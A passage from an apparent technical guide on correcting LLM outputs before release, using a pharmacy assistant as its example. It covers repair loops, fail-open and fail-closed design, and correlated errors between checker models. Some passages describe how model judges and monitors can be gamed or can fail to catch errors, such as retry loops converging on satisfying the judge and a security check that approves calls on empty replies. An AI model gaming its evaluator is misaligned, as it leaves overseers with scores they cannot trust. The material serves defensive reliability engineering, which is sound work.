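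Rewriting can also invalidate what the upstream model writes while the corrector is working. A check leaves the text unchanged, so the model can keep writing during it. Suppose the model writes "Take two tablets twice a day" and adds "A box of 30 will last about a week" before the corrector has finished with the first sentence. If the corrector changes the dose to one tablet twice a day, the box will last 15 days and the second sentence is wrong. The system has to discard that sentence and have the model continue from the corrected text.

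### Correcting one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* avoids this problem by making the upstream model wait for the corrector. The loop works as follows:

1. The upstream model writes one sentence, using the question and the answer so far.
2. The corrector receives the question, the answer so far and the new sentence. It copies the sentence if it is good and rewrites it otherwise.
3. The system adds the corrector's sentence to the answer and returns to step 1. It stops when the corrector returns nothing or the answer reaches its maximum length.

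In the pharmacy, the upstream model would receive "Take one tablet twice a day" before it calculated how long the box would last. The corrector also has less to do, because each correction influences the sentences that follow.

A 2-billion-parameter corrector paired with Llama2-70B-Chat achieved net win rates of 41.2% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness. Aligner, which corrects the whole answer at once, scored 21.3% and 7.2%. But the higher figures come from one column of a table that lists results by number of correction rounds. Harmlessness was negative in six of the seven earlier columns, with a low of −32.7%. It was −12.0% in the column just before the 36.0% result and 20.0% in the one just after.

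The researchers attribute the swings to unstable evaluation, so the 36.0% peak looks partly like luck. Helpfulness was highest four columns earlier, at 76.1%, and fell to 9.9% by the end as the answers became too long. An operator would have to choose the number of rounds using separate test data, and a safety corrector that makes answers more harmful in its early rounds needs much more testing before anyone relies on it.

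Another version of the method lets the corrector continue to the end of the answer after a given number of rounds. Its harmlessness score was positive in nine of ten columns, but it needed more computation.

#### What the extra calls cost

According to the paper, Aligner took ten times as long as *Stream Aligner* to show its first token because it has to wait for the entire draft. *Stream Aligner* also took 20% less time per token. However, the paper lists the added computation as a limitation, since a second model still has to process every sentence.

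Suppose the pharmacy's answer has eight sentences of 20 tokens each. The upstream model takes 0.25 s to write a sentence, and the corrector takes 0.125 s to copy or rewrite it. The first sentence would appear after 0.375 s instead of 2.0 s, but the whole answer would take 3.0 s for every customer. The system would also make 16 model calls instead of one, which would add another 0.8 s if each call needed 50 ms of network and start-up time.

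A smaller corrector adds less delay. On mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct by 11.3 percentage points, while a 2-billion-parameter corrector raised it by 6.1 points in nearly half the time.

The loop has no gate, so the corrector can damage any sound sentence. The pharmacy could add one by checking each sentence in parallel and stopping the upstream model only when the check flags one. The corrector would then rewrite that sentence, and the upstream model would continue from the new version. An answer with one flagged sentence would take about 2.2 s instead of 3.0 s. This is an estimate, because none of these studies tested the combination. The upstream model would also have to be able to continue a partial answer supplied by the operator, which not every rented model can do.

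### Copying faster than writing

Most of a good correction is a copy of the draft, so writing every token again wastes time. A language model normally runs once for each token it writes, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single run. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model saves time by proposing the next few tokens, and the larger model keeps those that pass its check. *EfficientEdit* (2025) applies this to editing code.

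A corrector doesn't even need the small model, because the draft in its input can supply the proposals. This variant, prompt lookup decoding, finds the last few words of the output in the input and proposes whatever came next there. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) uses it for repairing code and gives the writing speed as proportional to

(1 − (1 − d)^(K+1)) ÷ d,

where d is the share of the text that changes and K is the number of tokens proposed at a time. With ten proposed tokens, the expression is 8.6 when 5% of the text changes and 2.0 when half of it does. So a corrector that edits lightly can write more than four times as fast as one that rewrites heavily. Training a corrector to copy sound text therefore reduces its delay as well as the damage it does.

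The gain on ordinary writing is smaller. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) measured speedups of 1.4 to 1.7 times on 500-token outputs, mostly because the model was repeating itself. Some versions that proposed tokens indiscriminately ran about 14% faster on medical and legal text but used at least as much energy. The method hardly affects the wording, since 94% of 2,700 outputs matched ordinary decoding token for token. The speedup should be larger for a corrector than in these tests, because a corrector's input contains most of its output.

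*Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) goes further and has the model write instructions such as "copy lines 3 to 7". Software then inserts those lines, and the model processes them all in one run. Copying passages of 8 to 512 tokens this way was 6.8 to 303 times as fast as writing them out. In three collections of edits, 74% to 98% of the final text could be copied. Liu calculates that whole edits could be at most 29 times as fast for short documents, 3.4 times for Python fixes and 4.2 times for JavaScript fixes.

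Those figures are upper limits because they assume the model always picks the right lines. In a small trial, a trained model got only 12% to 17% of unseen Python fixes exactly right. When Liu shifted the correct line numbers by up to one, the share of perfect results fell from 100% to 15%. A mistake like that in the pharmacy could remove the warning about alcohol.

An operator who rents the corrector can ask it for a replacement instead, such as "change 'two tablets' to 'one tablet'", and have code apply it. This needs only a few tokens, but in Liu's tests, search-and-replace instructions reproduced between 81% and 94% of the intended edits, even though the instructions came from the correct answers. A replacement can go wrong when the phrase appears more than once. If the draft also contains "never take two tablets at once", code that replaces every match would make that warning wrong. The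 code should reject any replacement whose target doesn't appear exactly once.

None of these papers timed a safety corrector, but Liu's formula gives a rough idea of the possible saving. Suppose the pharmacy's corrector copies 150 of the 160 tokens and writes ten new ones. Even at the lowest copying speed that Liu reports for these passages, the rewrite would be

160 ÷ (10 + 150/6.8) ≈ 5

times as fast. It would take 0.2 s instead of 1.0 s, and the 99th percentile would fall from 3.0 s to 2.2 s. Liu didn't use specialised serving software, which would also speed up ordinary writing, so the gain in production might be smaller. Faster copying also does nothing about the two seconds before the first word appears, which come from holding back the draft.

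## Checking the correction, retrying and falling back

For every 100,000 drafts, the pharmacy's corrector produces 389 rewrites that contain a harmful error. Of these, 360 are failed repairs and 29 are sound drafts that it damaged. The operator can catch most of them by checking each rewrite before release, and can try again when a rewrite fails the check. This cycle of checking and rewriting is called a repair loop.

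### What to do after a rewrite

The check needs the request, the rewrite and the leaflet. If the rewrite passes, the system releases it. If not, the system tries again or uses a fallback.

When the corrector tries again, it should also receive the reason its first attempt failed. *Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) pairs each issue with a suggested fix and returns both to the model that wrote the answer. In the pharmacy, the message might be "Issue: the rewrite says one tablet a day, but the leaflet says one tablet twice a day. Fix: restore 'twice'."

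Commercial tools work similarly. In the process that AWS, Amazon's cloud service, documents for its guardrails, the system rewrites an answer that fails validation, based on the findings, and then validates it again. If the problem is ambiguity, the application asks the user to clarify. This is a useful way to end the loop, because rewriting can't reveal which strength of tablet a customer has at home.

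*Validator on fail actions*, a documentation page for the Guardrails AI software library, lists other responses to a failed check, such as inserting a preset value, leaving out the faulty field or returning nothing. The library can also fix the output in code, rerun the check and prompt the model again only if the fix fails. It logs every failure, which gives the operator a record of what the corrector can't repair.

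When the attempts run out, the operator has several fallbacks:

- **The original draft.** This is rarely safe. If the check identified every failed rewrite, 360 of the 389 original drafts behind them would contain a harmful error. It makes sense only when the flag concerned something minor, such as tone, or when a more reliable check has since cleared the draft.
- **A refusal.** This is always available, but the customer gets no answer.
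- **A template.** Code can insert the leaflet passage into a fixed sentence, so no model can alter the dose. The passage still has to come from the right leaflet.
- **A person.** A pharmacist can resolve cases that the software can't, but only during working hours and in limited numbers.

The pharmacy's loop could look like this:

```
function repair(request, draft, leaflet, problems):
    deadline = now + 4 seconds
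    for attempt in 1 to 2:
        if too little time remains for a rewrite and a check: break
        rewrite = correct(request, draft, leaflet, problems, deadline)
        if the corrector failed or timed out: break
        result = check(request, rewrite, leaflet, deadline)
        if result.verdict is exactly PASS: return rewrite
        if result.verdict is not exactly FAIL: break
        add result.problems to problems
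    return fallback(request, leaflet)
```

The loop releases a rewrite only after an explicit pass, so an empty or unreadable verdict leads to the fallback. Each attempt starts from the original draft, so damage from the first rewrite doesn't carry into the second, but the second attempt also loses anything the first one got right.

### RAIL Guard's remediation experiment

Verma and colleagues, who tested checks on tool calls, also compared three ways of repairing text. They collected 4,276 answers from the same four models to questions about healthcare, finance, law, education, customer support and programming. An evaluator scored each answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, and 426 answers (10.0%) fell below the threshold of 7.0. The researchers then ran each method on all 426, with up to three attempts per answer:

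- Blind retry ran the original model again without telling it what was wrong.
- A dedicated rewriting model, tuned for safety, received the evaluator's feedback and rewrote the answer.
- The original model received the same kind of feedback and revised its own answer.

| Method | Reached the threshold, all eight qualities | Reached it, five fixable qualities | Median attempts | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
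|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 3 | 4.74 |
| Dedicated rewriting model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 2 | 3.65 |
| Feedback to the original model | 60.3% | 86.6% | 2 | 4.78 |

The five fixable qualities are safety, fairness, privacy, reliability and user impact. The other three are transparency, accountability and inclusivity, on which between 82.5% and 93.0% of all answers fell short. Verma and colleagues call these three structural because rewriting the text does little to improve them. For example, rewriting can't add a citation to a source the model never had.

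On the fixable qualities, giving feedback to the original model did only about seven percentage points better than blind retry. The rewriting model did much better than either, but it reduced average usefulness from 4.70 to 3.65, a drop of 22.3%. Its rewrites also strayed further from the meaning of the original answers. GPT-5.2 scored usefulness separately from the main evaluator, though it had also generated some of the answers.

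The rewriting model had reached 96.9% by its second attempt, so a third added nothing. That supports a limit of two.

Self-repair, which sends feedback to the original model, failed on 169 answers. The researchers attribute 112 of these failures to the structural qualities. Another 21 answers got worse, 19 stopped improving near the threshold, and 17 involved difficult subjects or a model that didn't change its answer. A loop that releases its latest version when it runs out of attempts would therefore sometimes release an answer worse than the draft.

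Few of the 426 failed answers were dangerous, as a wrong dose would be. Only about 38 answers, or 0.9% of all answers, fell short on safety itself. Programming accounted for 175 of the failures and healthcare for 27. Blind retry succeeded on 13 of the 27 healthcare failures, self-repair on 16 and the rewriting model on all 27. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

### Better answers or better scores?

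The researchers work for Responsible AI Labs, which offers the RAIL Guard software. A bigger concern is that the same evaluator guided the rewriting and decided whether it had worked. A pass may therefore show only that the text satisfies that evaluator.

The threshold makes this more likely. The average score of all 4,276 answers was 7.45, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so many answers were close to the threshold of 7.0 and a small change in style could move one across it. The rewritten answers averaged 7.24, below the average for all answers. The scores for the three structural qualities stayed the same or fell after rewriting, so a pass on "all eight" apparently means a high enough overall score, not a good score on each. A safety corrector shouldn't use an overall score, because a clear and friendly answer could pass even if it gave the wrong dose.

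The evaluator has a fast mode and a more thorough one, and their scores correlated at only 0.456. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator's judgements may be biased and recommend comparing them with human experts' judgements.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) shows how far a score can drift from what it should measure. In its example, one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of another that reviewed contracts, and a third model judged the reviewer's explanations. The instructions came to require vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer was no better at identifying defects. Two attempts at one answer give a writer much less opportunity to adapt to the judge. Even so, Wahi warns that a retry loop can converge on satisfying the judge instead of doing the task when the writer keeps accumulating the judge's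 objections. In Wahi's own system, simple checks in code can overrule the model judge's approval, but the judge can't overrule them. The pharmacy could give the same authority to the code that compares doses with the leaflet.

Training a corrector on the evaluator's verdicts adds to this pressure. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same assessor to choose the corrector's training examples and to check its rewrites. That assessor rated 99.1% of flagged answers safe after one rewrite and at least 99.9% within three. The rest became refusals. Two outside models rated only about 77% of single rewrites as good on a stricter test, which also required a rewrite to keep legitimate information and help with any legitimate part of the request.

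Unsafe content that the assessor missed probably doesn't explain much of that gap, because the outside judges gave the rewrites an average of 3.98 out of 4 for safety and 2.84 for helpfulness. The assessor seems to have been mostly right about safety, but its pass rate didn't measure whether the answers were still useful.

#### An independent check

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, show what a more independent check could look like. They had a second model rewrite agents' reports that users might not understand. At 83 points in the agents' work, five people each judged either the original or the rewrite, without knowing which it was. The average share of people who rejected a report fell from 52% for the originals to 32% for the rewrites. The 95% interval for the improvement ran from about 10 to 32 percentage points, so the rewrites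 helped, but how much is uncertain.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the reports with the records of the agents' work, because a report can be easy to read and still be wrong. A model counted an average of 1.41 errors and omissions per original report and 1.13 per rewrite.

For the pharmacy, pharmacists who had no part in building the corrector could check a mixture of drafts and rewrites against the leaflet without knowing which was which. They should record wrong doses separately from lost advice, so that an improvement in one can't hide a decline in the other. The sample should include sound drafts that the detector flagged by mistake, because the corrector can only make those worse.

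### What a second attempt gains

If attempts are independent and each succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is

1 − 0.2² = 96%.

If a second attempt also had an 80% chance of repairing each remaining draft, only 72 of the 1,800 bad drafts that reach the corrector would still be unrepaired, compared with 360 after one attempt. But if the same 360 drafts fail every time, the success rate stays at 80%. The actual rate is probably between these two extremes. Suppose 15% of the drafts are impossible to repair, perhaps because the retriever found the wrong leaflet. The corrector must then repair about 94% of the others to average 80%, and a second attempt raises the total to only 84.7%.

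Hard cases seem to fail repeatedly. In RAIL Guard's experiment, about 10% of first answers failed, and more than half of those still failed after three blind retries. If every retry had the same 10% chance of failing, only one in a thousand would have. The result is consistent with each retry having about a 20% chance of success. Jiang and colleagues found a smaller effect when they sampled reports from one model. A single sample was usable 52% of the time. At least one of four samples was usable 84% of the time, compared with about 95% if the samples had been independent. With 16 samples, the figure was 97%.

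These figures also assume that the system can recognise a good rewrite. Suppose instead that the check catches 90% of bad rewrites, as the pharmacy's detector does with drafts, and never rejects a good one. The 1,800 bad drafts would then end up as follows, with rounded figures:

| Procedure | Repaired | Wrong answers released | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,440 | 360 | 0 |
| One attempt, then a check | 1,440 | 36 | 324 |
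| Two independent attempts | 1,699 | 42 | 58 |
| Two attempts, same drafts fail | 1,440 | 68 | 292 |

Almost all of the safety gain comes from the check. It cuts harmful errors from 589 to about 239 per 100,000 drafts, counting the bad drafts that the detector misses and the few damaged ones that pass. Of those 239, 200 never reach the corrector. The second attempt mainly reduces the number of fallbacks. It slightly increases the number of wrong answers, because each bad rewrite is another chance for the check to miss an error. If the same drafts keep failing, the second attempt repairs none of them and nearly doubles the number of wrong answers.

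Whether to retry therefore depends partly on the fallback. If a pharmacist spends two minutes on each case, 324 fallbacks take almost 11 hours and 58 take about two hours. If the fallback is a clear quotation from the leaflet, a retry is less valuable.

#### The time it takes

In *Agentic Moderation*, the step that reviews an answer and produces feedback took an average of 1.54 s across four models that read images and text. With a check that slow, a flagged answer in the pharmacy would take 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.54 ≈ 4.5 s, and a second attempt would bring the total to 7.1 s. The 99th percentile would rise from 3.0 s to 4.5 s. Only about 0.4% of customers would wait for a second attempt, so the 99.9th percentile would be 7.1 s.

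The four-second budget in the pseudocode starts when the draft is complete. It allows one attempt with this check, since two would take 5.1 s. With a 36 ms check, two attempts would take about 2.1 s.

The extra time doesn't always improve safety. On test requests designed to draw out harmful answers, the review step alone cut the share of harmful answers from 68% to 55% for one model that Ren and colleagues tested, but only from 63% to 62% for another.

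### When a safety component breaks

A check can also crash, time out or return something unreadable. When this happens, a system that fails open lets the output through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks it. *Countermind* (2025), which describes a security design for language models, adds an intermediate mode that allows only low-risk operations until the broken component recovers. In that mode, the pharmacy could keep answering questions about opening hours while it suspends advice on doses.

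A backup can reduce how often the choice arises. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) draws on the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider to distinguish fault tolerance from fail-safe behaviour. Spare components can keep a protection working after one part breaks, while fail-safe logic determines what happens when protection is no longer certain. A second copy of the detector would provide some fault tolerance, but the pharmacy would still need a rule for when both copies are down.

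Developers often make a system fail open without meaning to. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 40 popular open-source agent systems. In 30 of them, they found 146 gaps where the program should have rejected an invalid reply from a model but instead used a default or carried on as normal. For example, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the call. Two later safeguards would block the call if they received an error, but the check has already turned the error into an ordinary approval. Most of the gaps were less serious, and Weng and colleagues judged only 23 to be exploitable.

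*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) recommends that when a safety check times out, the system should respond according to the action's risk. It blocks high-risk actions and opens an urgent case for review. It may let lower-risk actions through, but it has to log and escalate them. Repeated timeouts trigger a circuit breaker, which puts the system into a reduced mode.

The risk also depends on which component broke. These figures follow from the pharmacy's earlier ones:

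| What broke | What the system could release | Chance of a harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| The detector | An unchecked draft | 2% |
| The corrector, after a flag | The flagged draft | 65% |
| The check, after a rewrite | An unchecked rewrite | 14% |

If ten unanswered questions do as much harm as one harmful error, as an earlier calculation assumed, blocking is worthwhile when the risk of a harmful error is above 10%. By that standard, the pharmacy should fail closed on a leaflet question if the corrector or the final check breaks. If only the detector breaks, releasing the draft does less harm than refusing to answer, and quoting the leaflet passage is better still, as long as the customer finds a quotation less than a fifth as bad as no answer. So for questions about doses, the pharmacy should withhold the draft and quote the leaflet. It can fail open on questions where a mistake would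 do little harm, such as where to find the batch number, and log those answers for review.

A refill order should fail closed no matter which component breaks. The executor hasn't run yet, so the system can hold the order and repeat the check later without sending anything twice. It should tell the customer that the order is still waiting, because someone who believes the tablets are on the way won't look for them elsewhere. If the customer is about to run out, the order should go straight to a pharmacist.

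## How errors pass through the corrector

An error can pass through the pharmacy's system while every component runs normally, which makes it harder to notice than a crash or a timeout. The corrector stops some of these errors, but it can also miss one or introduce one that later components repeat.

### Four paths through the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy sells a medicine in 200 mg and 400 mg tablets. A customer has the 400 mg tablets, but the retriever returns the leaflet for the 200 mg ones, which allows two tablets twice a day. The generator writes "two tablets twice a day", which is double the safe dose for this customer. The detector, the corrector and the final check all compare the draft with the 200 mg leaflet, and the draft matches it. None of them has the 400 mg leaflet, so another check of the same kind would not catch the error.

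The corrector can make this case worse. The generator may have learned the right dose in training and write "one tablet" despite the wrong leaflet. The corrector, following its instructions, would then replace the safe dose with a dangerous one. Ordinary code could prevent both outcomes if, before the generator runs, it compared the strength printed on the leaflet with the one in the customer's order history.

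An overcorrection can spread because later components use the corrected text as their input. Suppose a leaflet lists a dose of one antibiotic tablet twice a day for a week, and the draft repeats it. The detector flags the draft by mistake, the corrector changes "twice" to "once", and the final check misses the change. The refill tool then calculates that 14 tablets will last two weeks. When the customer asks, "Just once a day?", the upstream model reads "once a day" in the conversation history and confirms it. The answer, the refill date and the confirmation agree only because they all come from the same edit.

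A later model may add little scrutiny if it can read what the earlier ones concluded. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later stages just confirmed the earlier conclusions. In the pharmacy, every component that needs the dose would be safer taking it from the leaflet than from the corrected sentence.

An accurate correction can also break a tool that reads the answer. Suppose the pharmacy's reminder tool finds the dose by searching the answer for digits, as in "Take 1 tablet 2 times a day". The corrector removes a false claim about alcohol and, while rewriting, changes the dose to "Take one tablet twice a day". The customer sees nothing wrong, but the tool finds no digits and falls back on its default of one reminder a day. A customer who relies on the reminders then misses half the doses, and the fault takes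 longer to notice than a crash would.

*MASLab* (2025) classified the failures of AgentVerse, a system of cooperating agents, running on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Format errors accounted for 22% of failures on a science test and 57% on a mathematics test. Newer models probably keep to formats much better, but a corrector may still change digits if its instructions don't mention them. The reminder tool should have a separate dose field, which code fills from the leaflet.

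An error can also begin in the notes that the assistant saves to memory. Suppose a customer writes, "I'm fine with penicillin, but my daughter is allergic." The assistant answers correctly, but the component that writes notes saves "no penicillin allergy in the family". Two months later, the customer asks how much of a penicillin antibiotic to give the daughter. The retriever finds the right leaflet, and the draft gives the right dose for the child's age. The draft passes every check against the leaflet, because the leaflet contains nothing about this child. If the corrector also receives the note, it might even delete the leaflet's allergy warning as irrelevant.

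Correcting later answers wouldn't remove the wrong note. The pharmacy could store the customer's own sentence with its date, and ask about allergies again before giving advice that depends on them.

### Replacing the upstream model

Errors can also increase because one component changes and the others don't. Suppose the operator switches to a new upstream model that makes harmful errors in 4% of drafts instead of 2%. The detector, trained on the old model's drafts, now catches only 70% of them instead of 90%. The corrector still repairs 80% of the bad drafts it receives. The gating formula then gives these results per 100,000 drafts:

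| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a harmful error | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Missed by the detector | 200 | 1,200 |
| Flagged but not repaired | 360 | 560 |
| Introduced by the corrector | 29 | 29 |
| Harmful errors reaching customers | 589 | 1,789 |

The share of answers with a harmful error triples, from 0.59% to 1.79%. Doubling the error rate alone would have raised it to 1.15%, and the weaker detection alone to 0.91%. The combined increase is larger than the sum of the two because there are more bad drafts and the detector misses a larger share of them. Checking each rewrite would no longer help much. It would have cut the old total to 239 answers with a harmful error, but it would cut the new total only to about 1,259, because 1,200 bad drafts never reach the corrector.

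The operator's monitoring might not reveal any of this. The share of drafts that the gate flags rises from 2.78% to 3.76%, which could easily look like a change in what customers ask. With a slightly different model, where 3% of drafts were bad and the detector caught 60% of them, the gate would flag 2.77% of drafts, almost exactly as before, but 1.59% of answers would contain a harmful error.

A better model can lower the detector's catch rate. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 models as writers with 15 as checkers, found that weak models often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, that checkers catch easily. Stronger models make fewer of these, so their remaining mistakes are harder to detect. In the pharmacy, a model that halved the rate of harmful errors to 1% would bring no improvement if the detector's catch rate fell to 55%. *Risk Analysis Techniques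 for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) advises re-testing any agent after a software update. When the pharmacy updates its model, it also has to re-test the detector and corrector, even though their own software is the same.

### Why multiplying accuracies misleads

It's tempting to estimate a system's reliability by multiplying the accuracies of its components. Suppose the retriever returns the right leaflet 95% of the time, the generator writes sound drafts 98% of the time, and the corrector leaves 97% of sound drafts undamaged. The product is

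0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90,

which suggests that one answer in ten is wrong. The pharmacy's actual figure is about one in 170.

The product is too pessimistic because it assumes that every error makes the final answer wrong. A wrong leaflet does no harm if both leaflets give the same dose, and the corrector is meant to repair earlier errors. The gate also keeps most sound drafts away from the corrector. The calculation counts some errors twice, since the 2% of bad drafts already includes those caused by a wrong leaflet.

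With safeguards, multiplying usually gives a figure that is too optimistic. If one detector misses 10% of bad drafts and a second also misses 10%, the product suggests that only 1% get past both. That is correct only if their errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two checkers accept false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. The share of false claims that both accept is

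p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

With a correlation of 0.4, 4.6% of bad drafts would get past both detectors. That is 92 of the pharmacy's 2,000 bad drafts, rather than 20.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the Swiss cheese model to discuss layered safeguards. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Correlated errors make them line up more often. This problem predates language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

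### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models also share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In a larger group of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often, after allowing for other factors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

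*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. When models graded free-text answers, they favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

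A corrector has to find faults in another model's answer, so tests of checking are more relevant to it than tests of answering. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They measured how much a model's accuracy rose when they discarded the answers a checker rejected. Checkers from a different model family usually helped most, and models checking their own answers helped least. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the answering model's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Checking also helped less with factual recall than with mathematics, because recognising a wrong fact takes the same knowledge as stating the right one.

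*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar bias when models checked answers to questions about medical images. Every checker was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, even though the researchers hid which model had written each wrong answer.

These results suggest choosing a corrector from a different family than the upstream model, but the benefit may be small. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, and Gorbett and colleagues both compared pairs of models within and across families:

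| Test | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | Error correlation | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | False claims both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | Error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
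| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | False claims both accept | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes to read each model's verdict. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors but hardly changed how many false claims both accepted because, by the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong. Neither model in a pair had written the claims, so errors may be more closely related than these figures suggest when one model checks another's answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among small models estimating quantities, but no clear difference between same-family and mixed pairs.

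Of the 1,800 bad drafts that reach the pharmacy's corrector, the corrector fails to repair 20%, and the final check would miss the error in 10%. If these failures are independent, 36 wrong answers get past both. The number rises to 114 with the same-family correlation of 0.36, or to 92 with the mixed-family correlation of 0.26. Keeping the same family but halving the check's miss rate to 5% would reduce the 114 to about 75. The real correlations for drafts about medicines could be quite different, but an operator shouldn't accept a much weaker model just because it comes from another company.

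Song's experiment supports this. Song planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs written by one model and had several models review them. One review by the original model in a fresh session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may come from the reviewer's ability. A small, inexpensive outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

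#### Adding more models

Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is roughly

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all the judges agreed, they were right only about 91% of the time. The test deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible.

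Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In Chen's test, all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as expected from the pairwise correlations. That count is small, and a few mistakes in the answer key or the grading could account for some of it.

A majority vote can be wrong even when some of the models answer correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions about Colombian law, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. The paper recommends using better individual models or grounding answers in sources. For the pharmacy, grounding means getting the right leaflet to the corrector.

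Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without labeled examples. It presents each model with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. The pharmacy could ask its detector and final check whether a dose is within the leaflet's limit and, separately, whether it is above the limit. But the test misses consistent errors, where a model accepts a false claim and rejects its true opposite. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, while the test could establish errors in only 2% to 11%.

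### 150 production incidents

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examines 150 reports of failures in real systems, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing output that passed its health checks but was wrong. Operators took an average of 4.2 days to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34% of incidents, a failure in one component grew worse as it passed through others. In 22%, the output had the right structure but the wrong content. Some incidents belong to more than one group.

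If the pharmacy wrote 10,000 answers a day, its new upstream model would add about 120 harmful answers a day, or about 500 in 4.2 days. The true average time to detection is probably longer than that. The study covered only incidents that had a documented cause and had visibly affected users or alerted staff, so it left out failures that nobody discovered.

Retrieval caused the most incidents, 38 of the 150. In one, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's document index with a new embedding model, which turns text into vectors, but the system still used the old model for questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the retriever kept returning documents. The generator wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained. A corrector that received the same documents would have had only that irrelevant text to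 check the answers against.

Other failures spread within minutes. In eight of ten timeout incidents, one slow tool cut the whole system's output by 60% to 80%. In another incident, a tool returned malformed JSON, and an endless retry loop ran up $2,400 in charges over a weekend. The pharmacy's repair loop avoids endless retries by stopping after two attempts.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) built their taxonomy from detailed records of agents' runs instead of incident reports. According to Paul and Nandy, it draws on more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks and has 14 types of failure, which concern system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. An overcorrection that later components repeat would fit this taxonomy well. A wrong leaflet or a reminder tool that can't find digits would fit better among Paul and Nandy's 23 types, which also cover retrieval and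 data exchange between components. Both lists would help someone review a corrector's design.

### Containing failures

Paul and Nandy also tested five ways to contain failures. A circuit breaker stops sending work to a component that keeps failing and returns a prepared fallback. A quality gate evaluates one component's output before the next component uses it, as the pharmacy's detector and gate do with drafts. Isolation gives each component its own memory, connections and usage limits, so an overloaded component can't use up the others' share. A semantic validator checks whether a value makes sense, for example whether a quantity is within the expected range. A typed interface applies a schema check wherever components exchange data.

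| Method | Measured effect | Added delay or other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Components affected fell from 3.8 to 0.4 | Under 2 ms, but 30 s of fallbacks once triggered |
| Quality gate | Caught 73% of silent failures | 120 ms per request (median) |
| Isolation | Simultaneous requests affected fell from 78% to 28% | 18% more peak memory |
| Semantic validator | Caught 81% of wrong values with a valid structure | 80 to 150 ms |
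| Typed interface | 92% fewer failures in data exchange | 5 to 15 ms per connection |

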